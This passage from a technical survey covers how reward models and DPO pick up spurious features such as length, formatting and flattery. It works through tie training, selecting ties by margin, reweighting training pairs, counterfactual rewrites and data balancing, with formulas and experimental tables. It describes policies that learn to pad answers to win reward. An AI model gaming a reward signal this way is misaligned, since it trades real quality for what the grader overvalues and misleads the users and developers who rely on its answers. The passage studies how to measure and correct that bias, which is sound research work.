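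For example, suppose the winner is 2 units better and 1 unit longer in half of the pairs, and 1 unit better and 1 unit shorter in the other half. The average length difference is zero, but the formula gives a quality weight of 1.33 and a length weight of −0.67. Every pair then has a margin of exactly 2, because the length penalty makes up for the smaller quality gap in pairs with a shorter winner. Balancing has therefore replaced a preference for padding with a preference for leaving things out, and a policy could gain 0.67 by cutting 3 units of length and losing 1 unit of quality.

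*Style-Debiased DPO*, which adds weighted pairs to cancel the average difference in style, acknowledges this limit. Where factual content and style correlate across pairs, the method relies on limiting the amount of training and doesn't guarantee where longer training would end. Limiting training makes some sense because, when all weights are zero, the gradient on each weight depends only on that feature's average difference, so a balanced feature's weight doesn't change at first. It changes later, once the quality weight has grown and the correlation begins to affect the gradient.

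### Why more data from the same source does not help

The formula for $w_\ell$ depends only on averages over the source of the data. A larger sample from the same source estimates those averages more precisely, so the fitted weight gets closer to the same wrong value. For example, if raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, they will still pick it about 70% of the time in a million more labels.

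Moya and colleagues make this precise by splitting the loss in performance at deployment into two terms. The estimation term comes from having a finite sample and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. The shift term is the gap between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the data at deployment, and it does not depend on sample size at all. If the core features keep the same averages, the average log-likelihood of the labels changes by about

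$$\frac{\beta}{2}\, w_s \cdot \big(\mu_s^{\text{deploy}} - \mu_s^{\text{train}}\big)$$

where $w_s$ holds the weights on the spurious features and $\mu_s$ their average differences between winner and loser. With a length weight of 0.8, reversing an average length difference from +0.2 to −0.2 lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.16.

Relying on length does no harm by this measure if the averages stay the same, but there is no guarantee that they will, because the policy changes the data. Once a policy has learned to pad, its answers differ in length for reasons that have little to do with quality, even if the users and prompts stay the same.

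A small neural network showed the predicted plateau. Moya and colleagues generated core and spurious features, scrambled them with a fixed nonlinear function so that the network did not receive them as separate inputs, and trained it on preference pairs. On test pairs in which the spurious correlation was reversed, the network got about 25% right, which is worse than guessing. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post by Moya and colleagues about the paper, reports that accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

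### The loss on a tied pair

Since the fault lies in the averages, a repair has to add pairs with different statistics. Moya and colleagues add tied pairs. They pick each pair's winner by coin flip and train on it as an ordinary pair, so the loss function doesn't need to change. RRM and CROME, two methods for training reward models, also use ties.

Let $d$ be the difference in spurious features between the two answers of a tie. The margin is $m = \beta\,(\theta_s - \theta_{\text{ref},s}) \cdot d$ in DPO, or $w_s \cdot d$ in the linear reward model, since the core features cancel. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss is

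$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the margin $m$ between the two scores is zero, and it rises as the margin grows in either direction. For small margins the loss is about $0.69 + m^2/8$, so a tie works like a penalty on the squared difference in score between two real texts. It penalizes only the change in score caused by the edit that separates them.

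To get the gradient, note that the derivative of $\log\sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(-m)$ and that $\sigma(m) - \sigma(-m) = \tanh(m/2)$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}}{\partial \theta_s} = \frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)\, d, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}}{\partial \theta_c} = 0$$

where $\theta_c$ holds the weights on the core features. Moya and colleagues state it in this form in *Selective Tie Learning*.

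Suppose two equally good answers in the toy reward model differ by 2 units of length. With a length weight of 0.8 and $\beta = 1$, the margin is 1.6 and the gradient with respect to the length weight is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tanh(0.8) \times 2 = 0.664$. A training step of size 0.1 lowers the length weight from 0.8 to about 0.734 and leaves the quality weight at 1.0. Ten such steps bring the length weight to 0.31, just under the one third at which padding and quality increased the policy's reward equally in the running example.

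Random labels on tied pairs can correct the length weight because the loss is convex, so a wrong prediction moves the weights more than a right one. When the model scores the longer answer 1.6 higher, labelling that answer as the winner raises the length weight with a strength of 0.17, while labelling the shorter one as the winner lowers it with a strength of 0.83. Over many random labels the weight falls until it reaches zero, where the two pushes are equal. If developers instead always labelled the edited answer as the loser, they would teach the model to penalise the edit.

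In DPO, a tie pulls $\theta_s$ back to $\theta_{\text{ref},s}$, so if the starting model already writes long answers, the trained model will too. In a linear reward model, ties instead move the weight on length itself to zero. The gradient on core features is exactly zero only in this linear case. In a real reward model, quality and length share parameters, so a step that reduces the margin on a tie can also disturb how the model scores quality.

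### How many ties it takes

Ordinary pairs keep pushing the length weight up while ties push it down, so the result depends on the mixture. If a share $\alpha$ of the training set consists of ordinary pairs, and length does not correlate with quality in them, ties multiply the length weight by

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma_{\text{tie}}^2}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the mean squared length difference in ordinary pairs and $\sigma_{\text{tie}}^2$ the same quantity in ties. In the dataset with the 75% and 70% majorities, $\lambda_0$ is 0.5. If ties make up 10% of the training set and differ by 2 units of length, the length weight falls from 0.8 to 0.42. At 20% it falls to 0.27. The quality weight stays at 1.0. Ties that differ by only 1 unit are much weaker: 10% of them lowers the length weight only to 0.65.

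Ties also help where balancing failed. In the dataset that gave length a weight of −0.67, making 20% of the training set ties with a 2-unit difference raises that weight to −0.32. The quality weight falls slightly, from 1.33 to 1.26, because it is refitted to the pairs that length had helped to explain. With such correlations, the proof that ties reduce spurious weights needs the extra assumption that the ties do not strengthen the ordinary data's influence on those weights.

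Moya and colleagues tested this on the scrambled-feature network. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy on reversed pairs rose from about 25% to about 70%. The gain appeared only with larger training sets, of around 32,000 pairs, because with few pairs most errors come from estimation, and ties don't reduce those errors.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose between two invented hotels. Price, distance, rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size, number of employees and similar details were irrelevant, but in training they had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotels' true value. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three tests, which keep, remove or reverse that correlation.

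| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92 | 83 | 87 |

Both tie conditions added about 30% more examples, so the amount of extra data cannot explain the 10-point gap between them on the reversed test. The strongly contrasting ties did better on that test, as the formula predicts. But accuracy stayed below 92% when the correlation was gone, so the model probably still relied somewhat on the irrelevant details.

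### Ties and other kinds of corrective pair

Instead of training on ties, one could look closer at each pair, decide which answer is very slightly better, and train on that preference. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF trained AIs generalize better* argues against this because judges are most likely to fall back on length or polish in such close calls. If they do, the new labels strengthen the bias. Choosing the label by coin flip keeps the bias out of the label, but it can still affect the decision that the two answers are equal.

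A stronger alternative to a tie is an opposing pair, in which the truly better answer is also the shorter one. Each opposing pair lowers the length weight, while a tie raises it about half the time. The paper gives two reasons for using ties anyway. Developers can build opposing pairs only for a feature they can name and measure, whereas a tie acts on every feature that differs between its answers. Ties also stop pushing the weight down when it reaches zero, while too many opposing pairs can drive it negative, much as in the balanced dataset above.

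A reader of the post raised the harder problem that raters often reward what looks good at a quick glance, so the labels themselves are wrong. Ties can then help only if someone has a better measure of quality than the one behind the labels. For example, an expert who checks slowly could judge two answers equally good although one looks better at first, and training on that tie would reduce the reward for the quick impression. The authors concede that this would not remove any error the expert shares with the hurried rater.

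Collecting ties need not be expensive. The authors believe that some companies already let annotators declare ties and then discard those pairs.

### Which ties to keep

Even so, training on a large pool of ties takes computing time, and some ties barely change the reward model. If the model already gives both answers the same score, the gradient is zero. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues ask which ties to use when training can include only $k$ of them.

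They measure reliance on spurious features by the spurious energy, $E_s$, the mean square of the part of the margin that comes from those features. The influence of tie $j$ is the rate at which $E_s$ falls as the tie gains weight in training:

$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m_j}{2}\Big)\,\big\langle \nabla_s E_s,\; K_s^{-1} d_j \big\rangle$$

Here $N$ is the number of ordinary pairs, and $K_s$ measures how strongly those pairs resist changes to the spurious weights after the core weights have readjusted. The factor with tanh is the strength of the tie's push. The term in angle brackets is the push's alignment, which determines whether it reduces the current reliance on spurious features. When the ties' total weight is small, their influences add up, so the best set of $k$ ties is the $k$ with the largest $A_j$.

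The alignment can have the wrong sign, in which case a tie makes the reward model worse. For example, a reward model might have a weight of 0.8 on length and 0.4 on bold type, and a tie might pair an answer that is 2 units longer with one that has 1.5 units more bold type. The margin is then 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 in favour of the longer answer. The gradient shrinks this margin by both lowering the length weight and raising the bold weight. Ordinary pairs might resist changes to the length weight four times as strongly as changes to the bold weight, perhaps because bold type accompanies good content so closely that the quality weight can compensate for changes in the bold weight. The bold weight then rises by 0.3 for each 0.1 that the length weight falls. When both weights reach 0.7, the margin on the tie has dropped to 0.35, but if both features vary by 1 unit across ordinary pairs, the spurious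 energy has risen from 0.80 to 0.98.

Calculating influence requires the curvature of the loss and a way to measure the energy, and nobody can directly observe the spurious features in a language model. Moya and colleagues therefore also propose keeping the ties with the largest absolute margins, which requires only the scores of the two answers. If the differences $d_j$ follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in the ordinary pairs, the expected influence of a tie is proportional to $m_j \tanh(m_j/2)$. A tie with a margin of 1.6 then has about 13 times the expected influence of one with a margin of 0.4, and no other rule that uses margins alone does better on average.

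When ties were added one at a time in linear models with ten core and ten spurious features, the predicted influence had the same sign as the measured effect for 99.8% of ties, including every tie predicted to do harm. Choosing 100 ties by margin gave the same accuracy on reversed pairs as choosing about 300 at random, and nearly the same accuracy as choosing by exact influence.

The next test used a small neural reward model, again with scrambled features. Choosing 500 ties by margin or by estimated influence beat choosing 500 at random by about 7.5 percentage points, and also beat choosing 1,500 at random. This is the most direct evidence that the method carries over from DPO to a separately trained reward model, although the inputs were generated numbers, not text.

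For text, they returned to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and DPO. One task again concerned hotels, with seven irrelevant fields in each profile. Each tie paired the winning hotel's profile with a copy that took those fields from another hotel. In the other task, the safe answer was always preferred, and they inserted different numbers of an emoji into the two answers, usually more into the safe one. Each tie paired the safe answer with the same answer without its emojis. In both tasks, the tests reversed the correlation between the irrelevant features and the preferred answer.

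| Task | 500 ties chosen at random | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

In the hotel task, 300 tied pairs chosen by margin beat 750 random ones, and in the emoji task 500 did so. Choosing by margin worked as well as choosing by estimated influence in the hotel task and better in the emoji task, so the extra computation to estimate influence brought no benefit. The advantage over random selection shrank as the number of ties approached the size of the pool, because every method then chose nearly the same ties.

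These experiments assume a ready pool of valid ties. The experimenters had added the irrelevant features themselves, so they knew which ones they were and could change them without altering anything else. An automatic edit of a real answer may make it worse, and a good reward model will then correctly give the pair a large margin. Keeping the pairs with the largest margins would select these broken ties first, and training on them would teach the reward model to ignore real differences in quality. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties and how many to use.

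### Reweighting the pairs already in the dataset

Developers without tied pairs can change how much their existing pairs influence training. *Patterning in Practice* does this for a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B Instruct and trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public preference dataset. Wang and colleagues begin with RM-Bench, a benchmark that reveals style bias. It contains right and wrong answers, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in Hard pairs. A reward model that ignored style would score about equally well on all three.

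They then estimate how each training pair affects the loss on each kind of test pair. They sample many slightly different versions of the trained model's parameters, favouring those with a low training loss. If versions with a lower loss on a given training pair also tend to have a lower loss on Hard pairs, giving that training pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The measure of this effect is the pair's susceptibility,

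$$\chi = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\,\phi,\; \ell_{\text{pair}} - L\,\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the loss on one group of test pairs, $\ell_{\text{pair}}$ the loss on the training pair, $L$ the average training loss, and the covariance is taken over the sampled versions. To turn the measurements into a correction, they specify a target, which is a higher loss on Easy pairs and a lower one on Hard pairs. A matrix inversion converts the target into one weight per training pair, and they train the reward model again with those weights.

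The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. One target used three losses, one for each difficulty, and the other used fifteen, with separate losses for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety prompt.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-loss target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
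| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the original weights, the model preferred the wrong answer in most Hard pairs. The three-loss target cut the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard pairs from 45 points to 17. The losses that defined the target also came from RM-Bench, so RewardBench 2 is the more independent check. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points with one target and 4.3 with the other. So the reweighting made the model much less dependent on style, but there is no sign that it became better at judging quality in general.

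This method accounts for each pair's effect on the trained model, not just the average of a feature as balancing does, so it can in principle counteract leakage as well. Unlike tied pairs, it needs a benchmark that exposes the bias. It also can only redistribute weight among existing comparisons. If the dataset has no pair that compares a short correct answer with a long wrong one, reweighting cannot supply that evidence.

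Weighting each pair also lets researchers trace mistakes. With the three-loss target, accuracy collapsed on safety prompts that the model should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues traced most of the collapse to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this with an ablation, a rerun that treated those pairs differently. They used this finding to design the fifteen-loss target.

The weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma also reduced the bias of the 2-billion and 27-billion versions without being recalculated, and they partly worked on Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from a different developer. This suggests that the dataset has a fault that several models learn in much the same way.

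## Changing one feature of an answer and measuring the reward's response

A tied pair corrects a reward model only if its two answers are equally good, and developers first have to know which features to vary. Both problems call for counterfactual pairs, in which two versions of an answer differ in only one feature. To diagnose a reward model, developers choose a feature, rewrite many answers to change only that feature, score both versions of each answer and average the differences in score. They also ask people to compare the versions, because rewarding a feature is a fault only if the feature doesn't make answers better.

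### Why a correlation is not enough

An easier approach is to check whether unedited answers with more of the feature score higher. The six answers below show how this can mislead. The reward model that scores them has a weight of 1.0 on quality and no weight on length.

| Answer | Length | Quality | Score | Score after adding 3 units of padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
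| C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Length and score have a correlation of 0.72, and the three longer answers score 1.33 more on average than the three shorter ones. But padding an answer doesn't change its score, so the gap exists because the longer answers in this sample happen to be better. With the toy reward model, which has a weight of 0.8 on length, the gap would be 3.73, but length would cause only 2.4 of it.

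Developers can compare the reward model with people by using the Bradley-Terry formula to convert an effect on reward into a predicted preference rate. A padding effect of 2.4 gives a predicted rate of 92%, so if raters choose the padded answer only 40% of the time, the model overvalues padding. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) instead collects human judgements on 100 edited pairs for each feature and calculates the miscalibration rate, the share of pairs in which the model and the majority of raters prefer different versions.

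### Texts edited by people

The edited film reviews in Teney and colleagues' experiments came from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), who introduced this kind of data in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They sampled 2,500 reviews from IMDb and gave each one to two workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers had to reverse the sentiment, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. For example, one changed a rating from 3 stars to 8, and another made praise sarcastic by adding quotation marks.

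The researchers inspected every revision and rejected about 2%, which left one revision for each of 2,440 reviews. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned $0.65 for it. The whole study, which also covered sentence pairs for natural language inference, cost $10,778.

These edits change the core feature, so the label changes too. Features the editors leave alone then appear equally often with both labels. In the original reviews, "romantic" tended to appear in positive reviews and "horror" in negative ones, and linear classifiers relied on both words. Editors had no reason to change these words, so they no longer predicted sentiment in the combined data. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a small recurrent network and for BERT, an early pretrained language model.

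| Training reviews | Network, original | Network, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The network trained only on original reviews did little better than chance on revised ones. Doubling the number of originals barely helped, whereas adding revisions to the training data raised its accuracy by 36 points. BERT had less room to improve, but when trained with revisions it also did 4 to 5 points better on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp texts than when trained on the same number of unedited reviews.

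Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from the training reviews to measure how well the unedited words predicted a review's verdict. The network still classified 60.2% of test reviews correctly, although the remaining text was compatible with either verdict.

Even careful human edits were imperfect. Two editors of the same review agreed on only about a quarter of the positions they changed, so there was no single minimal edit. BERT could also learn to tell revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, so the edits introduced detectable patterns.

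### When edits cover only some of the relevant features

Later results with such data were less encouraging. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), Huang, Liu and Bowman found that edited sentence pairs improved a model no more than a similar number of ordinary ones, and sometimes made it less robust to difficult examples.

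Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace the problem to features that nobody edits. If editors flip every label by changing the verb, numbers, like any other unedited feature, appear equally often with both labels. Numbers then help a classifier predict the label no more than a spurious feature does. They prove that, in a linear model, edits covering too small a share of the core features lead to a larger error than no edits at all.

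The same thing can happen to a reward model. Suppose the winner of every ordinary pair is 1 unit more correct and 1 unit more relevant. The quadratic approximation from the previous section pulls each margin towards 2, so the two weights should add up to 2, for instance 1 each. If we add an equal number of pairs in which an edit has reduced only correctness, by 1 unit, these pull the weight on correctness towards 2, and the best fit becomes 2 for correctness and 0 for relevance. Adding a third group of the same size, in which an edit has reduced only relevance, by 1 unit, brings both weights to 1.33.

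To test the idea on real text, Joshi and He sorted edited sentence pairs by type of edit and trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half of them edited. The baseline was trained on the same number of examples, all unedited. The table gives accuracy in per cent on test pairs with three types of edit.

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed negation |
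|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

Training on one type of edit helped on tests of that type but generally hurt on tests of other types. An exception was yes/no questions about a passage, where training on replaced words also helped with most other edits. Using more types of edits without increasing the total number of examples improved accuracy on MultiNLI, which has more varied sentences. But when Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on all the edited data, it reached 70.0% on MultiNLI, compared with 73.8% when it was trained on the same number of unedited examples.

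Editors also introduced a bias. Inserting "not" is a quick way to make two sentences contradict each other, and the edited data linked negation words to contradiction more closely than the original data did. On test pairs that contained a negation but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

### Rewrites by a language model

A language model can edit thousands of answers for a few dollars, but it makes its own kinds of mistakes. Simple automatic methods that swap or delete a few words often fail to change the target feature. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a gamer who writes that he unfortunately had to rent a console but can't wait to buy the game. Replacing "unfortunately" with "fortunately" was supposed to make the text negative, but it did not.

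One method keeps the main concepts of a text and generates new wording around them. Compared with automatic minimal edits, the new texts flip the label more reliably, read more naturally, and work better as training data on nearly every test. They are much less suitable for measuring a reward model, because a new sentence about the same subject can differ from the old one in length, detail and tone as well as sentiment.

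Larger language models can follow an instruction to change one feature and nothing else, but not perfectly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which introduces the CROME method, calls ideal counterfactuals for text intractable and uses model-written approximations. The score difference between an answer and its rewrite can be divided into parts, as *VoirDire* (2026) does for language models that act as judges. These parts come from the intended change, accidental changes to quality, unintended changes to other features, and noise. A larger sample averages out the noise, but it doesn't remove a consistent error, such as the rewriter also correcting the spelling of every answer.

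### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) removes much of this error by rewriting each answer twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back. It compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original's. If the rewriter also corrects spelling, both rewrites will have correct spelling, so the correction won't affect the difference between their scores.

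Let $W = 1$ if an answer has the feature and $W = 0$ if it doesn't, and let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of answer $y$ that sets the feature to $w$. The estimated effect for one answer is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} r\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x, \text{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } W = 1 \\[4pt] r\big(x, \text{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if } W = 0 \end{cases}$$

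Whether the original answer had the feature or lacked it, the feature's effect is the score with it minus the score without it. Averaging over all answers gives the overall effect. One can also average separately over answers that originally had the feature and answers that lacked it, and Reber and colleagues found that these two averages could differ considerably.

A feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, illustrates the method. A reward model gave −7.6 to a review that started with a vowel and was full of typing errors. GPT-4o rewrote the review to start with a consonant but also corrected the errors, without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, whereas comparing the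 two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero.

The method rests on two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must follow the same distribution whichever way it changes the feature, and their contribution to the score must simply add to everything else. Write the score as $A(W, Z) + B(\xi)$, where $Z$ stands for whatever the rewriter never touches and $\xi$ for what it may change by accident. If $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ are the values after the first and second rewrite of an answer that had the feature, the expected difference is

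$$A(1,Z) + \mathbb{E}[B(\xi'')] - A(0,Z) - \mathbb{E}[B(\xi')] = A(1,Z) - A(0,Z)$$

because $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ have the same distribution. What remains is the effect of the feature.

In the running example, suppose the rewriter always tidies the grammar and the reward model adds 0.5 for that. Lengthening a short answer by 3 units then raises its score by 2.9, while shortening a long one by 3 units lowers it by 1.9. With single rewrites, the two errors would cancel if there were equally many short and long answers, but not if long answers contained more mistakes or the dataset had more answers of one kind. Rewriting twice gives a measured effect of 2.4 for every answer.

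### How well the cancellation works

Reber and colleagues tested this by adding typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. As they corrupted more words, the estimated effect of the initial vowel became more negative both when they compared natural reviews and when they compared single rewrites. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

Next they used a sentiment classifier as a stand-in for a reward model and measured the effect of length, which should also be close to zero. They resampled about 9,000 reviews until every long review was positive and every short one negative. The estimate from comparing natural reviews followed this artificial correlation, the single-rewrite estimate fell slightly below zero, and the double-rewrite estimate again barely changed.

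They then measured several highly ranked reward models. Comparing natural answers gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than rewriting answers twice did, and smaller estimates of the effect of sentiment. One of the models was an attempt to remove length bias and other faults from another. The double-rewrite estimate showed less improvement than the natural comparison did, and the newer model may have started to penalise complexity.

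Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing natural answers, but that depends on how much their rewrites changed length. In one example, a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134, a lengthened version scored 0.174, and that version shortened again scored 0.163. The estimated effect of length fell from 0.040 with one rewrite to 0.010 with two. But the final version still explained the first item, which the original had only named, so some of the 0.030 difference may be a real effect of length that the second rewrite failed to reverse. Reporting the score change per added word would make such estimates easier to compare.

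The cancellation fails if side effects depend on the direction of the edit. A model may add a useful example when it lengthens an answer, then cut that example when it shortens the answer again. If the example raises the reward by 0.5, the double-rewrite estimate of the padding effect is 2.9 instead of 2.4, and averaging over more answers doesn't remove the error.

The method also fails if the side effects of rewriting interact with the feature. Suppose padding raises the reward by 2.4 for a tidy answer but by only 1.2 for an answer that contains spelling mistakes. Since both rewrites are tidy, the method's estimate is 2.4 for all answers, including those for which the true effect is 1.2.

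Some texts don't have the feature being changed. When GPT-4o was asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it produced a question about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by hand and avoid datasets where they are common.

A control edit can replace the second rewrite. It resembles the real edit but leaves the feature unchanged. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) uses one to study systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It measures the effect of masking the correct answer in a passage, then subtracts the effect of masking other words to remove the effect of masking itself. *BiasReducer* similarly subtracts the effect of a matched control rewrite for verbosity and emojis. In the running example, a padding rewrite raises the reward by 2.9 and a rewrite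 that only tidies the grammar raises it by 0.5, so the difference is the correct 2.4. A control edit doesn't require a feature that the rewriter can reverse, but its side effects must still match those of the real edit.

### Edits that leave out a version of the feature

An edit that changes only the intended feature can still miss some of that feature's effects. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows this with a classifier that should judge a product review's helpfulness regardless of whether the reviewer likes the product. In the example, 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic.

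| Reviewer | Opinion of the product | Tone of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Likes it | Positive |
| Straightforward | Dislikes it | Negative |
| Sarcastic | Likes it | Neutral |
| Sarcastic | Dislikes it | Positive |

Suppose an editor receives a positive review and has to write what the same person would have written with the opposite opinion. The editor will probably assume the reviewer is straightforward and likes the product, and will write a negative version. If likes and dislikes are equally common, that assumption is right 90% of the time. But the reviewer might instead be sarcastic and dislike the product. That person would have written a neutral review if they had liked it, and an editor who always makes the most likely guess never writes that version.

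Training on these edits teaches the classifier to treat positive and negative reviews alike, but it can still treat neutral ones differently. In this example, that can happen only if the dataset has no neutral reviews, because editing neutral reviews would produce positive versions and connect all three tones. Mouli and colleagues prove with a linear example that such a gap can remain even when every possible input is edited.

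A measurement can also miss a feature's effect if it compares only some of the feature's values. Suppose a reward model scores an answer 2.0 in a positive or negative tone and 3.0 in a neutral one. Switching between positive and negative shows no effect of tone, yet a policy can gain 1.0 in reward by switching to neutral. Mouli and colleagues propose giving editors all the likely contexts, or drawing contexts at random in proportion to their probability, so that editors don't always choose the most obvious one. For a reward model, this means rewriting each answer in several tones, or padding it in several ways.

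### Checking an edit

Listing the claims in both versions of an answer and comparing them can show whether the meaning has survived. In the running example, the padded answer about bread must still mention yeast, carbon dioxide and gluten, and say nothing new about any of them. A second language model can make this comparison for thousands of pairs. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had two models rate rewrites from 1 to 10. When the rewriter worked from a direct instruction, GPT-5-mini gave an average of 9.4 for adding a feature and 8.0 for removing one. Tying each edit to the passages that express the feature raised its average for removals to 9.3. Such ratings help find bad edits, but the rating model may overlook the same things as the rewriter.

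Developers can often check whether the target feature has changed by counting. The padded answer, for example, should have 40 words, compared with 17 in the original. For features such as confidence or flattery, they need a classifier or human readers. The same methods can show whether anything else has changed, such as bold type, exclamation marks, spelling mistakes or reading level. To check for changes in features that nobody thought to measure, developers can use Reber and colleagues' second rewrite, which changes the target feature back. If the edits were clean, this would restore the original distribution of scores. When Reber and colleagues tried this with sentiment in a set of chatbot answers, the resulting distribution differed from the original.

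However, developers should not discard edits because the score changed more than they expected. They want to measure that change, and removing the largest changes would make a biased reward model look unbiased.

People who did not write the edits should also check a sample of them. Kaushik and colleagues had three other workers check each label in their sentence pairs, then settled disagreements themselves and discarded about 9% of the data as a result. For a reward model, raters can judge whether the two versions make the same claims and which one is better. With 100 pairs, a preference rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a sample of that size can reveal a strong preference but not a slight one.

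*VoirDire* allows imperfect edits as long as their accidental effects are small relative to the intended one. How small they must be depends on whether the measurement is meant to detect a bias or check a repair. Suppose padding rewrites also blur the explanation slightly, which lowers the score by 0.2. A true padding effect of 2.4 then appears as 2.2, and the bias is still obvious. But if a repair reduces the true effect to 0.2, the same rewrites show no effect, and the repair wrongly appears complete.

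## Building pairs against a known feature such as length or flattery

When developers measure a reward model and find that it overvalues length or flattery, they can change its training pairs to weaken that preference. Balancing the pairs they already have takes the least work. They can also have a language model write new pairs, which lets them choose how the two answers differ, but then they have to decide which answer to label as better.

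### Balancing, augmenting and truncating the data

Singhal and colleagues tried the easier approach in 2023, with reward models and policies built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They first estimated how much of a policy's gain in reward came from length by grouping answers into 20-token length ranges and comparing the average reward within each group before and after PPO. Improvement within groups made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, the dataset with human labels. It made up 27% on RLCD, whose answers a language model wrote, and 53% on Stack, which uses upvotes. The rest came from a shift towards longer answers. Changing PPO itself, for instance with a stronger KL penalty, often shortened the answers but lowered the reward, and length still accounted for most of the remaining gain.

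They then changed the preference data in three ways. They balanced it by dropping pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference. This removed at least a quarter of the RLCD data, where the longer answer had won 63% of the pairs. They augmented it with 25% more pairs, in which the rejected answer to a prompt was labeled as better than an answer written for a different prompt. They truncated it by training a reward model, keeping roughly the half of the pairs on which that model was least confident, and training a new model on those.

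The correlation in the table is between length and score among eight answers to the same prompt. The win rate is against the policy from unchanged data, with language models as judges. Before PPO, answers averaged 100 tokens on WebGPT, 203 on Stack and 59 on RLCD.

| Dataset | Preference data | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Policy's answer length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Unchanged | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
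| WebGPT | Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | – | – |
| WebGPT | Augmented | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| WebGPT | Truncated | 58.8% | 0.67 | 141 | 44% |
| Stack | Unchanged | 70.0% | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
| Stack | Balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack | Augmented | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| Stack | Truncated | 59.5% | 0.31 | 244 | 44% |
| RLCD | Unchanged | 80.0% | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
| RLCD | Balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
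| RLCD | Augmented | 80.0% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |
| RLCD | Truncated | 77.2% | 0.57 | 97 | 50% |

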